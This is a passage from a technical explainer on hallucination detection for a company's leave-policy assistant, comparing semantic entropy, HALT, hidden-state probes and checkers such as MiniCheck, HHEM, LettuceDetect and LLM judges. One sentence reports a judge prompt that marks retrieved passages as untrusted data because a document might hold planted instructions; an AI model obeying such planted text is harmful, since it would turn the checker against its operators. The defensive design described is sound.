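where *p*(*s* | *x*) is the probability of the whole answer *s*, the product of its token probabilities. A discrete version doesn't need those probabilities. It takes the share of sampled answers in each cluster as the cluster's probability, so it works on text alone, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

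Suppose the leave assistant answers the question about the legal minimum ten times. Seven answers say 28 days in various wordings, two say 20 and one says 25. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, so 0.80 indicates moderate doubt.

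The score of 0.80 applies to the question, so it is the same for an employee who was told 28 days and one who was told 25. SelfCheckGPT would score each answer separately against the same ten samples. "28 days" conflicts with three of them and scores 0.3, while "25 days" conflicts with nine and scores 0.9.

Now suppose the law changed after the model was trained, and all ten answers give the old figure. They form one cluster with probability 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. The wrong answer gets the best possible score, and SelfCheckGPT also gives it a zero. Drawing more samples would not change this. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as those a model picks up from false training data.

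The clustering can also separate answers that agree. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The method put these in separate clusters and reported a confabulation, although the answers were consistent. The same could happen if the leave assistant said "28 days" in one answer and "5.6 weeks" in another.

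Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google queries and arithmetic problems. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 at predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a supervised classifier on the model's activations. For long answers, the team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split them into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied. This works, but it requires many more model calls.

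Later researchers have made the method more efficient. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian way of estimating semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, or about six instead of ten.

### HALT

Averaging token probabilities hides a single wrong word among ordinary ones, as happened when "ten" replaced "five" in the leave answer. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the whole sequence. For each token, its detector takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, then adds five computed quantities, such as the chosen token's rank and how evenly the probability was spread over the alternatives. These 25 numbers per token go into a small recurrent network, which processes the sequence step by step in both directions. The detector classifies the answer from the 15% of positions that produced the strongest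 response inside the network, so that a few uncertain tokens can still affect the result in a long answer.

HALT needs no additional answers, but it does need training. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 labelled responses to chat, question-answering, summarisation and data-description tasks. They tested it on those four kinds of task and on six others, five of them involving reasoning. They measured its performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for faulty answers and the F1 for acceptable ones.

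| Detector | Macro-F1, all test data |
|---|---|
| Always giving the same verdict | 32.7 |
| Perplexity | 34.0 |
| Best classifier using only averages of HALT's inputs | 43.0 |
| Random guessing in proportion to the classes | 50.7 |
| Text classifier trained on the same data | 61.9 |
| HALT, with probabilities from Qwen 2.5 | 62.7 |
| HALT, with probabilities from Llama 3.1 | 67.0 |

Shapiro and colleagues take the gap between 43.0 and 67.0 as evidence that the order of the probabilities matters. It probably does, but 43.0 is worse than random guessing. The classifiers that use averages seem to have given the same verdict in most cases, which exaggerates the gap. The text classifier is a fairer comparison, and HALT outscores it by five points with Llama and by less than one with Qwen.

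HALT's results on the six unfamiliar tasks depended heavily on which model supplied the probabilities. Its scores ranged from 47.7 to 76.9 with Llama and from 32.7 to 62.9 with Qwen. The Qwen version scored lowest on algorithmic problems, where the Llama version scored 76.8. Each model also needs its own detector. When the Llama version received Qwen's probabilities, its overall score fell from 67.0 to 54.0. Training a detector takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

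In most of these tests, Llama or Qwen supplied probabilities for text that other models had written. Shapiro and colleagues also ran HALT on answers that Llama 3.1 wrote itself and compared the results with published scores for older methods. The figures are AUROCs on two question-answering datasets, CoQA and SQuAD, and one news-summary dataset, XSum.

| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
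| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction classifier | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

HALT beats SelfCheckGPT by 25 points on SQuAD but loses to it by 26 on CoQA. Averaged over the three datasets, SelfCheckGPT is slightly ahead, though it needs 20 extra answers. Semantic entropy scores far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, and on XSum it does worse than chance. Farquhar and colleagues asked the SQuAD questions without the accompanying passages, so the two sets of results may not be comparable. Still, a team that chose semantic entropy because of its original score could find that it performs much worse on a different kind of text.

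### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These lists are called hidden states. A linear probe takes one hidden state *h*, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computed *h* when it wrote the answer, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation.

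Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train the probe's weights without the obvious training examples, which are answers that someone has marked right or wrong. For each training question they sample ten answers, compute the semantic entropy and label the question "high" or "low". The probe learns to predict that label from the hidden state of a single answer. At run time it needs no extra samples, and it can even use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

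Kossen and colleagues tested this on four question-answering collections with models including Llama 2 and Mistral. On kinds of question absent from the training data, their probes did better than probes trained on correctness, though not as well as methods that sample ten answers. They argue that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so its hidden states should encode it more directly than they encode facts about the world. But a probe trained this way misses the same errors as semantic entropy. If the model confidently repeats the outdated legal minimum, the training label is "low", and the probe learns to pass such answers.

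Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, return to correctness labels and try to make the hidden state more informative. They insert a few extra vectors, typically about five, among the embeddings of the input text. Training adjusts these vectors and the probe's weights but not the model's. In effect, the vectors are a prompt that doesn't correspond to any words and that brings out whatever the model encodes about the answer's reliability. Because the vectors change the hidden states that follow them, the service has to either run the text through the model a second time or let the vectors influence the answer.

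The tests used three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. PEP clearly beat the plain probe in eight of the nine combinations of model size and question type. The largest gain was on trivia with the biggest model, where the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868. Even when applied before the model had answered, PEP beat a plain probe with access to the full answer in eight of nine cases.

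Neither kind of probe worked well on unfamiliar data. Mrykhin and Malykh trained the probes on two of the three collections and tested them on the third, this time with the model Gemma 3.

| Test collection, absent from training | Plain probe | PEP |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| Medical exams | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| School mathematics | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. Probes trained on trivia and medical questions had learned almost nothing that helped them detect arithmetic errors.

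### Invented names and dates in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, and a single score doesn't show a reviewer which of them may be wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that scores each token as the model writes it. The method looks for invented entities, such as names, dates, places and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text.

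To get training labels, the researchers asked models for long, detailed answers about science, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked each entity in the answers as supported or not. The method therefore relies on sources only during training. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

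An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and an average would dilute them. Obeso and colleagues trained plain linear probes and a stronger version that also adds small trainable adapters to the model's layers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters:

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
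|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

These probes were not trained on the medical or mathematical material, so their results on it show much better transfer than Mrykhin and Malykh's probes achieved. Their more varied training data may explain the medical result. The mathematical result is more surprising. In that test, a solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions tend to score higher. If longer solutions are also wrong more often, some of the 0.875 reflects length. Training on varied long answers still seems important, because probes trained only on short trivia answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many examples they received.

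The results also weaken Farquhar and colleagues' argument that arbitrary errors must be a principal category. They reasoned that semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors, yet it outperformed a supervised classifier, which can learn to detect any kind. But that classifier had an AUROC of only 0.687. Supervised probes now comfortably outperform semantic entropy on familiar data, so consistent errors could be more common than that comparison suggested.

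Even so, Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. On long answers, the best ones catch about 70% of invented entities, with a false alarm rate of 10% per correct entity, so an answer with 30 correct names and dates would have three flagged on average. The team also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score got too high and making it say "I don't know". On a set of hard factual questions, Llama originally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it early raised that proportion, but reducing false answers by a worthwhile amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

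The method's focus on entities also means it can miss false claims that contain no invented details. In "The law guarantees 28 days of paid leave for military training", for example, the number might be real but belong to a different entitlement. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors are of this kind and that their method was not designed to detect them.

### Reading a closed model's text through an open one

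The company with the leave assistant rents its model and can't see the hidden states, but it can run the finished text through a small open model and examine that model's hidden states. Manakul and colleagues tried a crude form of this in 2023, using the open model LLaMA to compute token probabilities for GPT-3's passages. The average probability scored 75.4 for detecting false sentences, barely above the 73.0 for random guessing. They suggest this is because models phrase things differently, so one model's ordinary wording can be improbable under another.

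Trained probes transfer between models more easily. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check text from another, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the first model's own text. Detection worked better when the model reading the text was larger, both in their experiments and in Mrykhin and Malykh's. Obeso and colleagues also found that text from larger models was harder to check, perhaps because a small model reading it lacks the knowledge to recognise that an obscure claim is true.

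In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested seven reader models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each reader processes the answer once, and a classifier combines 18 kinds of measurement from that pass, chiefly how much each part of the model attends to the source document and how widely that attention spreads. The classifiers learned from up to 72,135 labelled samples. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and four open models, the best AUROC for each reader fell between 0.814 and 0.837. The smallest reader scored 0.825, higher than four of the larger ones.

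Singh and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the task and the quality of the measurements limit performance, not the size of the reader. Size might matter so little simply because their readers receive the source document along with the answer and only need to compare two texts, whereas a reader without a source has to know the facts. Their results fit this explanation. On a collection of medical hallucinations, where background knowledge presumably helps, the AUROC ranged from 0.952 to 0.990, and the best score came from a reader with 7 billion parameters. One of the 18 measurements is also the score of a separate hallucination checker, which is the same whichever model does the reading. This can only have made the readers' results more similar, though the effect may be small, since the two attention measurements had over 88% of the weight in one of the component classifiers.

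They also emphasize that a Llama reader with 3 billion parameters outperformed one with 8 billion. The margin is at most half a percentage point on about 2,260 test answers, which could easily be chance.

On a collection the classifiers had never seen, the AUROC dropped to between 0.733 and 0.768. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faulty and acceptable answers they classify correctly, was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for a dedicated fact-checking model. Singh and colleagues attribute the weaker results to having cut training documents to 1,200 characters, when the new ones averaged about 3,000. They expect retraining to close most of the gap. Their method cannot help with the question about the legal minimum, because there is no document to check the answer against.

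### What the company could run

| Method | What it needs from the service | Extra work per answer | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 20 more answers, then comparisons | None |
| Semantic entropy | Text, or token probabilities | About 10 more answers, then comparisons | None |
| HALT | Top 20 token probabilities | One small network | About 60,000 responses |
| Semantic entropy probes | Hidden states | Almost none | None |
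| Prompt Embedding Probes | Hidden states | One more pass through the model | 6,473 to 10,000 answers per collection |
| Entity probes | Hidden states | Almost none | About 25,000 answers |
| Proxy analysers | Text and the source document | One pass through a small open model, plus a separate checker | Up to 72,135 samples |

The experiments with one model reading another's text show that the hidden states need not come from the model that wrote the answer, but using a separate reader adds an extra pass. For a company that rents its model and has no labelled errors, the realistic choices are SelfCheckGPT and the discrete version of semantic entropy. Running either on every answer would multiply the bill, so it would make more sense to run it only when the assistant states something that the retrieved passages don't cover, such as the legal minimum. HALT becomes an option if the provider returns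 the top 20 probabilities, which Shapiro and colleagues say most modern services do, but HALT's training data don't include the company's kind of question.

### A limit on detection without labelled errors

Whether a detector has seen labelled errors also matters in theory. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector with unlimited time and computing power could always tell whether a model hallucinates.

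In this setting, every possible statement is either true or false. The true statements form a set *K*. The detector has a list of candidate sets that includes *K*, but no indication of which one is *K*. The statements that the model can produce form another set, *G*, and the model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*. At each step, the detector receives one more true statement, and every true statement appears eventually. The detector can also check whether the model can produce particular statements. It then outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step onward.

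True statements alone may not be enough to detect a hallucination. Suppose, for example, that a model is willing to cite any section number of a rulebook. The rulebook may have any finite number of sections or infinitely many. The model hallucinates if the rulebook is finite, but otherwise every citation is correct. The detector receives genuine section numbers, possibly with repeats, and nobody tells it when it has seen them all.

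Suppose the detector has seen sections 1 to 40. An adversary can repeat those numbers until the detector guesses "hallucinates". If the detector never makes that guess, the adversary lets the rulebook end at 40, and the detector is wrong. If it does, the adversary releases sections 41 onward until the detector changes its guess, then starts repeating again. The detector either settles on the wrong guess or switches back and forth forever, because a true statement can rule out a set that is too small but never one that is too large.

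Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements is possible exactly when the detector could identify *K* from the same statements. One direction is easy, since a detector that knows *K* can check each of the model's statements against it. For the other direction, they run the detector on each candidate set as if the set were a model's output. This rules out sets that contain statements outside *K*, and the true statements rule out sets that are missing any of them. Eventually, the first candidate on the list that passes both tests is *K*.

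Working out a set from its members is a problem that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold posed in 1967, and it is usually unsolvable. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) notes that it is impossible even for the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that simple pattern-matching rules can describe. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their own setting with the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and say that no detector exists for these. That appears to be a slip. The smallest number in each set identifies it and must turn up sooner or later. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

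Detection becomes possible for every list of candidate sets if the detector receives every possible statement labelled as true or false. The detector checks whether the model can produce each false statement and reports a hallucination if it can. In the rulebook example, it only has to learn that section 41 doesn't exist and find that the model would cite it. It never flags a model that produces no falsehoods, and it eventually flags any model that produces one, because every false statement appears among the labelled ones at some point.

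Karbasi and colleagues argue that their negative result applies even more strongly to real detectors, since real data contain errors, real statements aren't always clearly true or false, and real computers are limited. This argument is only partly convincing, because the theorem requires a perfect verdict on everything a model could ever say, whereas a monitoring team would be content to find most of the bad answers. The detector in the theorem also can't learn how often or with what probability the model produces a statement, which is the evidence semantic entropy uses. Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.790, achieved without any labelled errors, therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

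The positive result is weaker than it sounds because the detector in the proof doesn't generalise. It works only once someone has given it the exact falsehood that the model produces, which may take longer than any service will exist. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. The experiments with probes suggest that labels help mostly with errors like the ones they cover, and the labels that Obeso and colleagues used were far from perfect.

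A detector could flag every answer that repeats the outdated legal minimum if someone at the company labelled the old figure as an error. But that person would have to know the new figure, and could instead add it to the documents that the assistant searches.

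## How is an answer checked against the documents it was given?

Once someone has added the legal minimum to the leave documents, a detector can compare the answer with the passages that the system put into the prompt, instead of looking for signs that the model was unsure. This comparison measures groundedness, so a hallucination here means a claim that the passages don't support, even if it is true.

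### From an answer to a score

Suppose section 4 of the leave policy reads: "Employees may carry over up to five days of unused leave. They must take these days by 31 March." The assistant answers: "You can carry over ten days. You have to take them by 31 March, and your manager must approve the request first."

The checker splits this answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone ("them" becomes "the carried-over days"). It then compares each claim with either all the passages in the prompt or only those whose embeddings are closest to the claim's, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. Many checkers also give a support score between 0 and 1 (the scores below are invented).

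| Claim | Evidence in section 4 | Verdict | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees can carry over ten days | "up to five days" | Contradicted | 0.03 |
| Employees must take the carried-over days by 31 March | "by 31 March" | Supported | 0.97 |
| A manager must approve the request | None | Not addressed | 0.08 |

With several passages, each claim needs a rule for combining their scores. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, count a claim as supported if at least one document supports it. For a claim *c* and documents *D*₁ to *D*ₖ, that means taking the highest score:

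$$s(c) = \max_{j} M(D_j, c)$$

where *M* is the checker. The last step combines the claims into one score for the answer. The share of supported claims is 1/3, and the lowest support score is 0.03. These two rules behave very differently in long answers. If one claim in 20 is wrong, the share is still 95%, which looks excellent, whereas the lowest score exposes the error. But the lowest score also collects false alarms. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of good claims, and does so independently, it will flag 14% of correct three-claim answers and 64% of correct 20-claim answers.

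Verifying every claim also takes many checks, even for a short text. Tang and colleagues cite biographies of 110 to 150 words that contained 26 to 41 facts. With five documents to check per fact, each biography needed 130 to 205 checks.

### Natural language inference

The comparison step uses natural language inference (NLI), a technique older than chatbots. An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The order of the texts matters because one can support the other without the reverse being true. In an example from *hallucination evaluation model*, the documentation for a detector made by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, "I visited Iowa" supports "I visited the United States", but "I visited the United States" doesn't support "I visited Iowa".

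NLI models learn from large collections of labelled text pairs such as MNLI and ANLI. Tang and colleagues argue that these pairs are too simple to prepare a model for checking chatbot output, where one sentence can contain several facts and the evidence for each can be spread over several sentences. In one of their examples, a speaker in an interview reports that airlines blame the weather and labour problems, which they say they can't control. A second speaker accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. A model summarised this as experts disagreeing with the airlines, which is right about labour and wrong about the weather. To find the error, a checker has to assess the claims about weather and labour separately and combine the remarks of both speakers.

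Tang and colleagues built a benchmark for such cases, LLM-AggreFact, from ten collections of human-labeled claims. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters got a balanced accuracy of 61.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### MiniCheck, HHEM and LettuceDetect

Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write harder training examples. They started with a claim written by a person and split it into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. For "Ana can carry over five days", the pair might be "Full-time staff can carry over five days" and "Ana works full time." GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and other documents that each left one out. The complete document supports the claim and the others usually don't, although they look almost the same. A second method started from real documents and removed one sentence at a time.

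This produced 14,000 examples, and the team added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI. Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, scored 61.4% on LLM-AggreFact after training on ANLI alone and 74.7% after training on the mixture. GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with Flan-T5.

The latest version of MiniCheck, Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, has 7 billion parameters. Bespoke Labs says in the documentation that it again used only 35,000 training examples, and it credits much of the improvement to selecting them carefully. The licence forbids commercial use without a separate agreement, so the company with the leave assistant would have to negotiate one.

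Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives a pair of texts a single score for how well one supports the other. The free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, is small enough to run without a graphics card. Vectara hasn't published the training data in full, but Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Vectara, say in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the data include the training part of RAGTruth. Even so, Vectara reports that the free version catches only 54% of RAGTruth's faulty answers to questions and 32% of its faulty summaries.

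The paid version, HHEM-2.3, does much better in Vectara's own comparison, *Hallucination Detection*. It caught at least 76% of the faulty RAGTruth summaries at every document length, while the free version never caught more than 38%. Both accept documents of any length, but their accuracy on long ones differs. On interview transcripts, the free version's balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% when the transcripts exceeded 4,608 characters, while the paid version's stayed at 78%. Vectara attributes the drop to the short texts used to train the free version's underlying model. This can't be the whole explanation, because on meeting transcripts the free version's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 78.6% as the documents got longer.

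*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains a detector to mark the unsupported words in an answer. Its training data, RAGTruth, contains 18,000 responses in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts. The detector receives the passages, question and answer together, and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into spans. A reviewer who sees "ten days" highlighted can find the error much faster than one who sees a score of 0.03.

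*lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b* (2026) describes version 2, a small language model that quotes each unsupported span and labels it as a contradiction, a fabricated reference or an unsupported addition. The spans are still only approximate. On RAGTruth, version 2 has an F1 of 81.8% for deciding whether a response contains an error, but 57.4% for marking the right characters, compared with the 58.9% Kovács and Recski reported for the old version. The labels may be approximate too. The documentation shows two sample outputs for the same sentence about France's population, one marking the whole sentence as a numerical error and the other marking only "2 million" as an unsupported claim.

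### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training, only a prompt with instructions, the passages, and either the claim or the whole answer. A typical prompt appears in *ThinknCheck* (2026), which used it to create training data for a compact checker that reasons before giving its verdict. It tells the model to explain its reasoning step by step and then write YES or NO, using only the facts in the document. But it also says that the model has "access to a wealth of information", which seems to encourage the use of outside knowledge that the rest of the prompt forbids.

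*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives the judge more detailed instructions. The judge may return "supported" only if the evidence covers the whole claim, and must return "refuted" if a passage contradicts any important part. The prompt also labels the claim and the passages as untrusted data, presumably because a retrieved document could contain text that the judge would otherwise follow as an instruction.

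The wording of the prompt can greatly change a judge's behaviour. Kovács and Recski quote results for GPT-4 Turbo on RAGTruth's summaries, where it caught 97.6% of the faulty ones but only 31.5% of its flags were right. Vectara tested an earlier GPT-4 on the same kind of summaries with a different prompt, and it caught 27% of the faulty ones, with 82% of its flags right. The model versions differ as well as the prompts. Judges this far apart would give a reviewer very different workloads.

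Tamber and colleagues compared judges and trained checkers on four collections of summaries. Without worked examples, GPT-4o had the best average score, 77.4%. On FaithBench, whose summaries were chosen because detectors disagreed about them, no judge or checker scored above 68.8%. The team then gave each judge nine other summaries of the same article, with human notes on their errors. This raised the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini from 68.8% to 84.0%.

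Few services could annotate nine responses for every document. The leave assistant is better placed than most because it answers hundreds of questions from the same section 4, and its reviewers already mark some of the answers. The reviewers would have to start again whenever the policy changed.

The main drawback of a judge is cost. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* says that checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it.

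| Checker | Output | Longest input | Speed or cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Probability of support for one sentence | 32,000 tokens before the document needs splitting | Over 500 documents a minute on one graphics card | 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Support score | No fixed limit | About 1.5 seconds for 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor | 74.3% balanced accuracy on RAGTruth questions |
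| HHEM-2.3 | Support score | No fixed limit | Paid service | 78% balanced accuracy on interview summaries |
| LettuceDetect v1 (large) | Unsupported spans | 4,096 tokens | 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics card | F1 of 79.2% on RAGTruth |
| LettuceDetect v2 (2B) | Unsupported spans with error types | 32,000 tokens | One pass through a model with 2 billion parameters | F1 of 81.8% on RAGTruth |
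| LLM judge | Verdict, with reasons if requested | Depends on the model | $107 for 13,000 claims with GPT-4 | 77.4% balanced accuracy over four collections with GPT-4o |

The figure for the new MiniCheck comes from Bespoke Labs' product page, *Bespoke MiniCheck*, and the input limit for LettuceDetect v2 comes from its developer, KR Labs. Only the two LettuceDetect results come from the same test, so the others can't be ranked from this table. GPT-4o is an old model, and current judge models may do better.

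### True but unsupported

In an example from Vectara's documentation, HHEM is given the premise "The capital of France is Berlin" and scores the statement "The capital of France is Paris" at 0.01. The low score is correct because HHEM, like the other checkers, only compares the two texts.

The legal minimum in the leave example fails in the same way. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the field, call content that the source neither supports nor contradicts an "extrinsic" hallucination, and point out that it is often accurate. (Kovács and Recski use the same word for any failure to follow the supplied documents, contradictions included.)

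Human annotators labelled 84 of the 750 summaries in FaithBench as "benign", meaning that the added information was true but absent from the article. Tamber and colleagues gave a judge annotated examples, and it flagged 34 of these summaries and passed the other 50. When "benign" was available as a third verdict, the judge chose it for only 10 of the 84. The judge's accuracy of 84.0% excludes these summaries and 67 others that the annotators found questionable.

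For the leave assistant, flagging the legal minimum is probably the right result, because the standing instruction limits the model to answering from the passages and an employee can't check a figure that has no source. But the reviewer should treat the alert as a sign that a document is missing, and not tell the employee that the figure was wrong.

A faithful summary of last year's policy is harder to deal with because it raises no alert. If that policy allowed ten days and the company uses the rule from Tang and colleagues, one supporting document is enough, so "You can carry over ten days" passes even when the system also fetches this year's policy. A judge following the instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* should reject the claim because this year's policy contradicts it. But under those instructions, a measurement for another year doesn't by itself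 refute a claim about this year, so the judge would need to see which year each policy covers. Splitting documents into passages can easily separate the rules from the date on the title page.

### Was it the search or the model?

Suppose a search for carried-over leave fetches only the sections on sick leave and parental leave, and the model writes "ten days" anyway. The alert looks the same as one for a model that had section 4 and misread it. Kovács and Recski name both causes, imperfect retrieval and a model that relies on its own knowledge instead of the documents. Changing the prompt or the model may fix the second cause, but the search still won't fetch section 4.

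A verdict of "contradicted" helps narrow down the cause, because the fetched passages can contradict the ten-day figure only if they cover the subject. A verdict of "not addressed" leaves the cause open. Several checkers don't distinguish the two. Tang and colleagues merged them into "unsupported" when they trained MiniCheck, and HHEM returns a single number. LettuceDetect v2 keeps the two verdicts separate.

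The reviewer can settle this by running the flagged claim through the checker again, against the whole approved collection or at least the results of a much wider search.

| Passages in the retrieval log | Rest of the approved collection | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Contradict the claim | (No need to look) | The model misread or ignored them |
| Don't address it | Supports it | The search missed a passage, and the model got the answer right from elsewhere |
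| Don't address it | Contradicts it | The search missed a passage, and the model invented an answer |
| Don't address it | Doesn't address it either | The collection has a gap |

In the last three rows the model is also at fault, because it should have told the employee that it couldn't find the answer. The first row has exceptions too, since a passage about contractors may contradict a correct statement about employees, in which case the search failed. The test also depends on the log containing the passages as they were when the model answered, because someone may have edited the policy since.

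The check can also miss a search failure. If an employee asks about carrying over leave and the system retrieves only the rules for contractors, the model may tell him that he can't carry over any, and the passages will fully support that answer. Alansari and Luqman describe detectors that check text against retrieved sources as extremely sensitive to the quality of those sources. To catch this error, the checker would have to compare the passages with the question as well as the answer.

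### Claims that lose their context

Splitting an answer can change its meaning. "If your manager agrees, you can carry over five more days" may become "You can carry over five more days", which is false. A pronoun can also be separated from the sentence that shows what it refers to.

The usual remedy is to have a language model rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. Tang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the collection. Rewriting didn't improve checking accuracy, which stayed at 75.3% for GPT-4 and fell by 0.6 points for their best small model. They suggest that models can often guess what a pronoun refers to because the document is about the same subject. They still expect rewriting to matter when the system has to search for evidence, since a claim like "They must take them by 31 March" doesn't identify the people or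 things to search for.

The alternative is to split the answer less. Breaking sentences into single facts improved GPT-4 by 0.3 points but made the best small model 1.4 points worse, and it multiplied the cost by two to four. Tamber and colleagues compared checking each claim separately with checking a whole summary at once. Averaged over their four collections, HHEM-2.1-Open did slightly better with separate claims (67.1% against 65.8%). The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck did better with whole summaries (73.5% against 71.2%), even though Bespoke Labs tells users to enter one sentence at a time. A team would have to try both methods on its own answers. Checking claims separately does show the reviewer where the problem is.

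### Conclusions that need several passages

A checker that compares a claim with one passage at a time will reject a correct answer that needs two passages to support it. Suppose an employee who works three days a week asks how much leave she can carry over. Section 4 allows five days, and section 2 gives part-time staff a share of every entitlement in proportion to their hours. The assistant correctly answers three days, but neither section supports this alone.

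Tang and colleagues propose joining the documents into one text before the check. They didn't need to do this for their benchmark, where no claim has evidence spread across documents, so they didn't measure its effect there. LettuceDetect joins the passages by design, and the new MiniCheck also has room for them, with an input limit of 32,000 tokens.

Longer inputs cause errors of their own, however. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), which tests a checker on LLM-AggreFact, the best result on the benchmark's full-length news articles is 76.5% and the next best is 70.1%. The six systems with the highest averages over the whole benchmark score 63.9% to 67.8% on those articles. A system's average is therefore a poor guide to how well it will check an answer against a long policy.

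Answers that the model has to work out rather than copy cause a related problem. The LettuceDetect v2 paper tested other checkers on answers from coding assistants. HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 49.7%, a 550-billion-parameter judge model also scored about 50%, and MiniCheck flagged every answer. The paper explains that newly written code doesn't literally appear in the documents, so the checkers treat it as unsupported. LettuceDetect v2, which was trained on such answers, reached an F1 of 83.5%, compared with 67.0% for MiniCheck. The part-time employee's three days don't literally appear in the leave policy either. Checkers trained on prose may handle simple arithmetic better than code, but a company should test this before relying on it.

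### Numbers and negations

One response in RAGTruth, about quartiles, has "highest 75%" where the source has "lowest 75%" or "highest 25%". Every word in the wrong phrase occurs in the source, so a checker that looks for matching words will miss the error. The free screen that Langfuse suggests, which looks for numbers absent from the supplied text, has the same weakness. It would catch "ten days" only if no fetched passage mentioned ten days of anything.

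Negations cause similar trouble. "Staff may not carry over more than five days" and "Staff may not carry over any days" share most of their words, but the first allows up to five days and the second allows none. An exception several lines away can reverse the meaning again.

Two of the newer checkers address numbers explicitly. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tells its judge to compare dates and quantifiers with those in the original claim, which guards against losing a "some" or "up to" when the claim is split. LettuceDetect v2 has separate labels for numerical and temporal errors, but none for negation. Its developers report results by collection and language but not by type of error, so a team can't tell how many wrong numbers the model finds.

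### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A model that judges its own answer may misread the policy the same way twice. For instance, it might mistake a per-child limit for a per-employee limit, then approve the answer based on that mistake. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* warns of an "echo chamber" when a language model judges a language model's output, even if the two models are different. The warning is plausible, but it appears in an advertisement for a detector that isn't an LLM judge.

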